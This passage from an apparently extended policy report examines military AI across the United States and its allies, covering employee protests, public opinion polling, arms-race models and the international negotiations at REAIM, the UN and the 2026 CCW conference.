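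Japanese scientists have objected for much longer. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, declared in 1950 and 1967 that they would not do research for war or military purposes. It reaffirmed those statements in March 2017, two years after the defence ministry began offering grants to universities and companies, and criticised the programme for letting the government intervene too much in research. Universities submitted 58 applications in 2015, 12 in 2018 and more than 100 in 2025. The council's stand therefore influenced universities for several years, though tight research budgets and growing regional threats seem to have weakened its effect.

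In Europe the most visible protest has come from musicians. In June 2025 an investment company belonging to Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, led a €600 million funding round for Helsing, which Ek also chairs. Deerhoof, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and other bands took their music off Spotify, and Massive Attack asked its label to do the same. Spotify could lose subscribers over the protest, but Helsing's customers are governments. Eight months later, Germany still approved its purchase of Helsing's attack drones.

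These cases disprove the broad version of the claim, that people outside the United States do not object to military AI, but they are not evidence about employees of the allied developers. It is not known whether engineers at Mistral, Helsing, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Sakana AI and the South Korean developers object less than Google's do, and an absence of news about them would not prove that they consent. Some may have complained privately, left without giving a reason or turned down a job there. Others may have signed contracts like Liguori's, which for years would have made her look content.

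### Why employees might object less

Outsiders see less of the protest at smaller companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, has about 190,000 employees, so the 1,000 people who signed the April letter were roughly one in 190. At that rate, a letter at a developer with 1,000 staff would have about five signatures, and newspapers probably wouldn't notice it. The rate among people who build AI is certainly higher, since most of Alphabet's staff do other work. Judging by OpenAI, people at smaller companies seem no less willing to sign. When "We Will Not Be Divided" had a little over 450 signatures, almost 400 came from Google and the rest from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. OpenAI had only a few thousand employees, so a larger share of its staff had signed than of Google's.

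Who a company recruits probably matters more. Helsing has built military systems from the start, and people who dislike such work have little reason to apply. Many of DeepMind's researchers joined to work on science or medicine and learned later that armies would use the results. This explanation fits Helsing well but not Mistral or Cohere, which compete with Google for the same people. If it is right, protest at Mistral should become more likely as its military business grows.

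The war in Ukraine may have persuaded many European engineers that weapons protect people like them, but it has not made DeepMind's staff in Europe accept all military work. They want Google to cancel contracts with the American and Israeli forces, though it also supplies Britain's Ministry of Defence, so they may object to the wars in Gaza and Iran more than to armies in general. But they also want Google to restore its old weapons pledge, which would apply to its work for British or Ukrainian forces as well.

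Whether employees protest may depend more on their trust in the government of the day than on whether the customer is their own government. Most of the Maven protesters worked in the United States, and one of the two uses that Google and OpenAI staff opposed in 2026 was the US government's surveillance of Americans. If trust is the better explanation, French or Canadian engineers could change their minds after an election.

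Labour law should, if anything, make protest easier in the allied states than in America. Employers can fire most American employees without giving a reason, and Google fired dozens of people after sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024. In Britain, Clarkslegal's *Trade Union Law Changes from April 2026* explains that a new employment law has made it easier for unions to win recognition. Unions have also gained a right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google responded by letting a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross in London. French companies with at least 50 employees must consult elected staff representatives about their strategy. The representatives cannot veto it, but the consultation gives employees at a company like Mistral a formal occasion to ask about military work.

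Size and recruitment are therefore the most convincing reasons to expect less visible protest at allied developers. Neither reason depends on national attitudes to war, and both would also apply to a small American arms startup.

### What protest has changed

Maven is the clearest case of employees ending a company's military contract. Google left in 2019, but other companies took over the project, and the armed forces reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the war with Iran. Google later returned to this kind of work. Its employees won a delay of about seven years between the 2018 principles and the removal of the weapons pledge. A delay can be valuable if lawmakers use it to write rules, but Congress passed no law on military AI to replace the pledge.

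The best evidence that protest can change a contract's terms comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 led to dissent among staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the departure of Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its work on hardware and robotics. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then added its limit on surveillance of Americans to the agreement. Outsiders cannot tell how much the employees' objections contributed, because customers were cancelling subscriptions at the same time.

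Pressure from customers helped OpenAI's critics, but it would be hard to repeat against most allied developers. Cohere and Helsing do not depend on consumers, and Mistral's public chatbot has far fewer users than ChatGPT.

Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli intelligence unit also followed a long campaign by employees, some of whom it had fired. They had kept attention on the issue, but the company acted only when the Guardian's journalists produced evidence it could not easily dismiss.

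Some contracts leave little that employees can change after signing. The Nimbus contract reportedly forbids Google and Amazon to shut off their services or deny them to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google could stop only by breaking the contract or waiting for it to end, so staff who want to prevent a use have a much better chance before the company signs. The secrecy around the Pentagon deal mattered because Google had already agreed to the terms by the time many DeepMind employees heard about the April letter.

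DeepMind's researchers may have more power than is apparent from their letters. Liguori argues that companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, and employees told Steinhorn that the company worries a good deal about losing researchers it cannot easily replace. An employee who spoke to the BBC was less hopeful, pointing out that people at the start of their careers are waiting to take the jobs. Both can be true, since a company can fill a vacancy and still lose months of work. So far the threat of departures has helped win a change to the gag clause, a small concession for Google, but it has won no concessions on the military contracts.

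Employees of a national champion such as Mistral might have more leverage than employees of American AI companies. The Pentagon could replace Google on Maven and Anthropic on its classified networks because rivals were willing to take the work. France has no comparable alternative to Mistral, so if enough of the company's engineers refused a military project, the ministry would have to use its own specialists, accept a delay or turn to a foreign supplier. For the same reason, ministers would press the company much harder to get its staff to do the work.

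## What the public thinks in the United States and allied countries

Voters are another possible check on how armed forces use AI. Polls on the subject seem to contradict one another, largely because they measure four attitudes: unease about AI in general, opposition to autonomous weapons, support for rearmament, and distrust of American suppliers. Many people hold some but not all of these views.

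General unease about AI is common in the United States, as it is among its European allies. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cluster17's *Pan-European Pulse* (2026), which surveyed 6,698 people in six EU countries that month, asked whether AI would bring society more benefits or more risks. Respondents overall split evenly, but 64% of the French expected more risks, compared with 47% of Germans. In Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Europeans and North Americans were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited.

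### Autonomous weapons, 2017 to 2021

The longest series of international polling figures on autonomous weapons comes from Ipsos, which worked for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty to ban these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) reproduces the question. Ipsos first told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of autonomous weapons, then described them as able to select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike the drones in use at the time.

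Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019) reports that opposition to fully autonomous weapons rose from 56% in January 2017 to 61% in late 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021), which covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries, found that opposition was still 61% two years later, with 21% in favour. Ipsos added countries each time, which may account for part of the rise.

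Allied publics were more opposed to autonomous weapons than Americans were in 2018, though sometimes only slightly. Opposition was 74% in South Korea, among the highest of any country surveyed. It was 59% in France, 54% in Britain and 52% in the United States, according to Amnesty International USA. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports that two-thirds of opponents in a later survey said machines should not be allowed to kill, and 42% worried about technical failures. Better engineering might reassure people who fear failures, but it would not address the moral objection.

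### The same questions in nine countries

The best recent comparison, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers a wider range of military uses. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries for the paper in early 2026. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is neutral. They also rated their agreement with several statements on a similar scale. The table gives average answers from four of the countries.

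| | United States | Britain | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | 5.22 | 5.08 | 5.39 | 5.33 |
| AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes | 4.85 | 4.67 | 5.03 | 4.92 |
| AI suggests attack options during combat | 4.83 | 4.45 | 4.93 | 4.80 |
| An AI defence system finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention | 4.31 | 3.89 | 4.42 | 4.15 |
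| Agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control | 6.05 | 6.13 | 6.12 | 6.17 |

The average American rating falls within the range of the three allies' averages on five of the six uses. The exception, which the table omits, is AI that recommends safe evacuation routes. Americans gave it 5.15, just above the German average of 5.10. Across all nine countries, which also include Finland, Italy, Spain, Taiwan and China, differences between countries account for only about 5% of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest is among people within the same country.

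In the last two rows, people agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, yet in three of the four countries they rated a system that does so slightly above neutral. The description of a defence system destroying enemy units on a battlefield probably raised the ratings. People also tend to agree with statements of principle. Campaigners and defence ministries can therefore both quote this survey in their favour. The averages exclude respondents who gave the autonomous system no rating, who made up between 22% and 33% of the sample, depending on the country.

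The survey also suggests that people can be uneasy about AI without opposing its military use. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to support military AI, and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were somewhat more likely to. But those who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, which Jungherr and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that some respondents may want their own side to have a dangerous technology because rivals will have it, though their data cannot confirm this. The French were the most pessimistic about AI of the six publics Cluster17 surveyed, but they accept military AI slightly more readily than Americans do.

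Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Germany, Brazil and China responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

Jungherr and colleagues did not survey Canada, Japan or South Korea, so their results cannot show whether people there accept everyday military uses of AI as readily as Americans do. The Ipsos surveys included all three countries but covered only fully autonomous weapons, and the last one predates the military's use of language models. Pew Research Center (2025) also polled all three, but on general feelings about AI and trust in the United States to regulate it, neither of which is a good substitute for views on military use.

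### American polls on the Anthropic dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon prompted several American polls in quick succession. On 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access.

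Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that 47% of registered voters sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The question's wording, that Anthropic's rules were meant "to prevent misuse", may have helped the company a little. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by an advocacy group, offered more choices. If a company refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits, 12% wanted it to force the company to comply, and 16% wanted it to ban the company from doing business in the country. The other 31% were unsure.

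In all three polls, roughly three in ten took a hard line against the company, but the parties were deeply split. Democrats backed Anthropic over Hegseth by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Many people also formed their opinions on the spot, since 56% told Morning Consult in February that they had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

Americans agree more about human control. ITIF reports that 79% wanted a person to always make the final decision before lethal force is used, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. ARI's poll found majority opinion in line with both of Anthropic's bans: 73% supported requiring a human operator's approval before an AI system could kill, and 62% opposed letting the government use AI to continuously track Americans' communications and movements.

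Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone later in March and found 51% against the military using AI to select targets and 36% in favour. In the nine-country survey, Americans had leaned towards accepting AI that identifies possible targets. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "select" suggests that the machine makes the decision. Americans had also read about AI-assisted bombing in Iran by the time of the Quinnipiac poll. Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on military surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against.

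American opposition to AI weapons depends partly on what other countries do. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). Most respondents expected foreign governments to use AI in attacks (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

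None of these polls covered the allied countries, so they cannot show whether the French would side with Mistral if it refused a request from the armed forces ministry, or whether Canadians would side with Cohere in a similar dispute.

### Support for rearmament

Many people in allied countries want to spend more on defence, though fewer want to pay for it. In YouGov's *How people in seven countries see the US, power, threats and alliances* (2026), conducted in June and July, the most common view in Britain, France, Germany and Canada was that their country spends too little, and 57% of Britons thought so. Americans, whose country already spends far more, are less keen. In May, 34% wanted to increase defence spending, 29% wanted to keep it the same and 29% wanted to cut it, according to YouGov's *Foreign Policy and the Military* (2026).

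Support falls when pollsters mention the cost. Politis' *Politico Poll* (2026) describes a February survey in which Public First polled 2,000 people in each of five countries. When the question mentioned trade-offs such as higher taxes, more borrowing or cuts elsewhere, 28% of the French and 24% of Germans supported higher defence spending, down from 40% and 37% a year earlier. YouGov also found people generally unwilling to pay, except in France, where 53% would accept cuts to public services. The two French results conflict, perhaps because the pollsters worded the choice differently, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

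These spending questions cover defence as a whole. A voter who wants more soldiers and shells may have no opinion about AI, or may think it a waste of money. The surveys also leave out Japan and South Korea, so they can't be used to compare support for rearmament there with support in Europe.

### Distrust of American suppliers

Only 16% of Cluster17's European respondents trusted American technology companies to handle personal data responsibly, while 51% trusted European companies. Trust in American companies was 13% in France and 9% in Germany. Poland was the exception, at 38%. It was also the only one of the six countries where most people saw the United States as an ally or partner.

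People's views on personal data are an imperfect guide to their views on military software, since someone who doesn't want an American company to read their messages may not mind the army using that company's maps. But the same survey found that 87% wanted Europe to depend less on other major powers, even at a higher economic cost.

The closest figures for Canada and Britain are about the United States as an ally rather than American companies. In the February poll by Public First, 57% of Canadians called the United States an unreliable ally, according to European Pravda's *Poll* (2026). Britons were more evenly divided, with 39% calling it unreliable and 35% reliable. These answers don't necessarily show opposition to American suppliers, because a person can distrust President Trump and still think Google's cloud is secure.

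All of these figures on distrust predate the June 2026 cut-off, so it cannot have caused the distrust they measure. YouGov's seven-country survey began while Anthropic's Fable 5 was switched off, but its main findings are not about AI. It found that majorities in all six countries other than the United States still wanted good relations with the US.

### Opposing the weapon and backing the supplier

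In France, 59% opposed autonomous weapons in 2018, and 83% agreed in 2026 that Europe must develop its own defence capabilities. Only 17% disagreed about defence capabilities, so if both figures described the same population, at least 42% would hold both views. This calculation is rough because the samples are more than seven years apart. But average opposition to autonomous weapons across the Ipsos countries hardly changed between 2018 and 2021, and French respondents in 2026 still agreed strongly that machines should not make life-and-death decisions alone.

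A French voter can consistently want Mistral, rather than a foreign company, to summarise intelligence for the army and also insist that an officer approves every strike. The French seem comfortable with such intelligence work, since in the nine-country survey they rated the analysis of satellite images higher than Americans, Britons or Germans did. Germans combine similar views. They agreed with the principle of human control even more strongly than the French, and 89% of them wanted Europe to have its own defence capabilities.

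These surveys did not ask about Mistral, Helsing or Cohere, so support for a domestic supplier can only be inferred. People who want European capabilities may not want a French company to provide them, and 56% of the French do not trust European technology companies with their data. A government that promotes a national champion can probably count on public sympathy for its aim of independence, but that sympathy is not consent to whatever the army does with the models.

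### Whether opinion has changed policy

The proposed treaty on autonomous weapons is a good test of whether governments follow public opinion, because majorities opposed the weapons for years. In 2018, South Korea and the United States declined treaty talks, according to The Journal, although 74% of South Koreans and 52% of Americans opposed such weapons. In October 2019, YouGov asked people in ten European countries, including Germany and Italy, whether their country should work towards an international ban. According to Swissinfo's *Poll*, 13% said no, and support reached 80% in the Netherlands. None of the ten governments was then working for new international law on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019).

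One likely reason is that people give the opinion little weight when they vote. In *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, Jungherr and his colleagues (2026) describe publics as "surprisingly permissive" about military AI and note that policymakers live in the same climate of opinion as everyone else. They expect public resistance to be strongest against fully autonomous killing, though they did not measure how governments respond. If they are right, a ministry can avoid most of the resistance by keeping an officer in the process, even one who has only seconds to check the model's suggestion.

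The Pentagon went ahead in its dispute with Anthropic even though more of the public opposed its position than supported it. It risked little backlash from Republican voters, most of whom agreed with Hegseth. A judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on legal grounds.

The best candidate for a contract changed by public pressure is OpenAI's, but that pressure came from customers and staff, not from voters.

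Public distrust of American suppliers may have had more influence, because it suits what several governments already want. The French and German domestic intelligence agencies have moved away from Palantir, and Canada has put public money into Cohere. But ministers had their own reasons to worry about dependence, so we can't tell from the polls whether they followed the public or just agreed with it. German lawmakers have gone ahead with rearmament without broad public support for its cost. Their budget committee approved the purchase of attack drones in February 2026, when only 24% of Germans supported higher defence spending in response to a question that included the trade-offs.

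## Whether more national programmes make an arms race likelier

Gallup found in 2025 that Americans become more willing to build AI weapons when they hear that another country is building them, and governments tend to react the same way. Political scientists call the result the security dilemma, a term John Herz coined in 1950. When a state arms because it feels unsafe, its neighbours cannot be sure that it only wants to defend itself, so they arm too, and all of them end up poorer and no safer.

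The security dilemma is worse when outsiders cannot tell defensive equipment from offensive. A minefield threatens only those who enter it, but a language model that summarises intelligence is as useful for planning an invasion as for repelling one. Rivals also cannot count copies of a model as they count missiles, so they have to estimate, and cautious planners choose high estimates.

Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters in February 2026 that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side gains by arming whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. According to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, he said that Russia and China "are moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. If every ally reasons this way and backs its own developer,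 that might lead to more racing.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI affects the danger. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

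A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, while if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the whole gap in capability between the weakest and strongest possible teams when µ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap when µ is 4.

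Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected gain is s × e × ε/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its own AI is now more dangerous by ε, so its expected loss is ε/n. It stops cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(e × n). The chance of disaster is then 1 − µ/(e × n).

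When e and µ are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance rises to 80%. The formula applies only when µ is smaller than e × n. When µ is larger, every team takes full precautions and the danger disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know more. The table shows the results of all three formulas for a fierce race in which taking risks greatly improves a team's chances (e = 1, µ = 1) and a milder one in which skill matters more (e = 0.5, µ = 4).

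| What each team knows | Fierce race, two teams | Fierce race, five teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When the enmity between teams (e) is 0.5, five teams become safer than two once the importance of skill (µ) passes about 3.8.

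In this model, knowing about rivals' progress increases the danger, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree on limits.

### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster ruins every team, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose between safe and unsafe development over many rounds, and a disaster ruins only those that took risks. A team that takes precautions in half the rounds runs half the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game. Teams benefit more from caution under these rules, because a careful team can outlast a reckless one.

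Neither assumption fits military AI well. If a targeting system mistakes a school for a barracks, the people who die usually live in another country, and the state that cut corners may lose very little. That gives the state less reason to be careful than either kind of model implies.

In other models, competitors react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is moderate, the same two firms can settle into either racing or a slower pace. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour the slower pace, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out racing. Each firm's expectations about the other can therefore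 matter as much as the number of firms, which is a reason to take diplomacy seriously.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from an invented scenario in which three companies develop AI at full speed, taking 18 months and running a 75% chance of catastrophe. Government limits on risk would cut the chance to about 40%. These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts. In every case the paper reports, removing the contest between the companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordinating. This matters for allied policy because a ministry that wants a model nobody else can switch off does not need to finish first.

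Two arguments, one about time and one about numbers, support the opposite view. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that safety researchers have less time to learn from each level of capability when developers hurry to the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries in 2020 aiming to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities). On this view, each new project adds to the chance that someone will be reckless, even if no one is hostile. But a project adds to the danger only if it can build something dangerous, and few of the 72 can have been close to that at the time.

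### Whether the allies are in this race

The race model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, so it cannot represent both the high enmity between the United States and China and the low enmity among the allies. France and the United States are allies that share intelligence, and France would much rather see an American company succeed than suffer a disaster. In the model, even five teams take full precautions if enmity is 0.2 or lower, µ is 1 and no team's capability is known.

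The effect of adding a team also depends on its rank, because when every team knows the others' capabilities, only the runner-up affects how careful the leader is. Suppose enmity is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap, 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Adding a third team with a capability of 0.4 doesn't change this, but adding one with a capability of 0.8 narrows the gap to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

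Allied developers are in a similar position to the trailing team at 0.4. Mistral is months behind the best American and Chinese models, and the leading American companies already compete with one another. As long as allied developers trail, they give the leaders little extra reason to hurry. The governments backing them hope they will catch up, which would increase the danger.

Much allied spending goes to applications, such as Germany's attack drones, Britain's targeting web and the AI agents for Canadian navy maintenance, and does not add teams to the race. South Korea's contest to build a national model and Canada's investment in Cohere come closer to doing so. Cohere's planned merger with Aleph Alpha would reduce the number of teams by one, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

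Military applications of AI can start a separate race, though. An army that fears its neighbour's drones wants more drones and faster targeting, whichever company has the best language model. These regional races depend on local rivalries, such as those between the two Koreas or between Russia and its neighbours, and small programmes can matter a good deal in them.

### How the allied pattern could raise the risk

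Duplication mostly wastes money. If France and Germany pay for two separate battlefield data systems, neither gains much over Russia or China, and the two countries have no reason to arm against each other. A rival might still respond to both programmes, even though they share one purpose, because it sees them as separate efforts.

Allied systems that do not work together are expensive, and they could also be dangerous. If French and German commanders see different pictures of the same battlefield, one force may fire on the other's troops or give its government a false report during a crisis. But variety can also make allies safer, because an error in software that every ally uses would mislead all of them at once.

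Exports could spread the arms race to more countries. A developer with a small home market needs foreign customers, and its government has a reason to help it find them. Singapore's defence technology agencies began working with Mistral in 2025. In February 2025, Helsing announced 6,000 attack drones for Ukraine, on top of an earlier order for 4,000. France is offering Arcadia to its allies.

None of these deals is good evidence of a new arms race. Ukraine bought its drones three years into a full-scale invasion, and no sale by Mistral or Cohere is publicly known to have prompted a buyer's rival to arm. A sale to one side in a dispute short of full-scale war would be a better test. Arthur Mensch's promise not to interfere with customers' decisions would make such a sale riskier. The exporting government could still refuse an export licence for a drone, but it has far less control over a model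 whose weights anyone can download.

Whether an export adds to the danger also depends on what the buyer would have done without it. If the buyer would have bought similar software from Palantir or a Chinese company, the sale changes little except the supplier. A European supplier might insist on better terms, though Mistral has shown no sign that it would.

Pressure to catch up might also weaken safeguards. In the version of the race model where teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risks. With five teams and enmity at 1, a team with a capability of 4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, while one with a capability of 1 chooses 0.2. Some allied behaviour fits this pattern. France treats defence AI as an essential security interest, which allows faster purchasing, and Mistral published Large 4 before finishing the model's cyber safeguards.

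But the United States has also demanded "any lawful use" and reversed several oversight requirements, even though it is ahead. Being behind is therefore not the only reason to loosen safeguards, and may not be the main one. Companies also release unfinished products for commercial reasons. Brekelmans's remarks show that a minister can use the same fear of Russia and China to argue for both speed and care, so talk of a race is not enough to show that a government has loosened safeguards.

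### How it could lower the risk

A government that does not fear losing access to American AI has less reason to stockpile technology or to go along with an American operation it dislikes, and it may find it easier to cooperate. Waldersee reports that tensions between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements on military AI in February. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, but a domestic language model would do little to protect the island. Neither source shows that dependence on American AI caused the hesitation.

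Supporters of national programmes also hope that a state with its own technology will have more influence in talks about limits, but the record so far does not support this. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons before the main weapons conference of November 2026. None of the seven is known for a developer comparable to Mistral or Cohere. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have more at stake in the industry, did not join the proposal.

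This comparison cannot show that national champions make governments less willing to accept limits, because the six also have larger armed forces or more dangerous neighbours than most of the seven. South Korea is a partial exception, since it promotes domestic models but also started a series of international summits on military AI with the Netherlands.

### The declaration at A Coruña

The third of these summits took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its declaration contains 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Under the declaration, states should also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

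Thirty-five of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration on the day. The list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, including France, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. Twenty-four of America's 31 NATO allies have endorsed it. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have not, and neither have the United States, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Fear of Russia may explain the Polish and Baltic absences, although Finland, Romania and Ukraine share that fear and endorsed the declaration.

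RSIS notes that the A Coruña document was the first of the three summit documents that neither the United States nor China supported. Both were among the more than 50 countries that endorsed the 2023 document. The United States endorsed the 2024 blueprint, but China did not. The Chinese delegate at A Coruña spoke of openness and mutual learning, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, but China did not sign.

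The allies who did sign gave up little. An expert commission had recommended five measures to the summit, and the declaration took up only two. It left out a permanent forum for talks, a network of experts and a binding agreement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Votes at the United Nations

The clearest split between the United States and its allies came in November 2025, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a resolution that called for international efforts to address the risks of military AI and set up a three-day meeting. The committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted no, joined by Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia but by none of its treaty allies.

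*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American objection that a UN resolution risked "creating a global governance regime". Because the resolution concerned only a three-day meeting, the objection makes more sense as opposition to any process that might later produce rules.

The allies have mostly voted for modest resolutions on autonomous weapons but have not led the campaign for them. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the 15 states that abstained included Poland, the three Baltic states, Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine.

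The next resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The United States voted against it. Only 13 states opposed it or abstained, so few American allies can have been among them. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Belgium and the Philippines among its sponsors in committee, but not Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Japan or South Korea. The resolution called for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiation", so allies could vote for it while committing themselves to almost nothing. In the committee's 2026 vote, 163 states supported the latest resolution, up from 156 a year earlier (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

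America's allies disagreed over limits on AI in nuclear command systems. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the dangers of such use by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It called on nuclear powers to ensure that humans keep ultimate control over the use of these weapons. France and Britain, the two allies with nuclear weapons of their own, voted no, as did the United States and Russia, the United Nations reported. Japan abstained, citing the balance between AI's opportunities and risks, according to Transcend's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

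### The November 2026 weapons conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide, among other things, whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons.

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported binding rules (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the wording became weaker during the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposed "protocol", the convention's usual form for binding rules, became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still included an instruction for states to "negotiate" an instrument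 with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone.

The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's chair, Julien Thöni, said that states would start drafting over the next two years (The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026)). The instrument may be useful, but Russia and the United States can each still veto it.

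Løvold, who edits a newsletter for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, blames both Russia and the United States. In his account, Russia was the last obstacle on the final night, and American diplomats had helped weaken the text earlier. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also lists Israel among the opponents. Belgium was the only NATO member among the seven countries that proposed negotiations. More allies may have spoken up for a treaty during the week, but they could not have forced one through a body that works by consensus. They could start talks elsewhere with willing states, as happened with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties.

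### Britain's Manchester Compact

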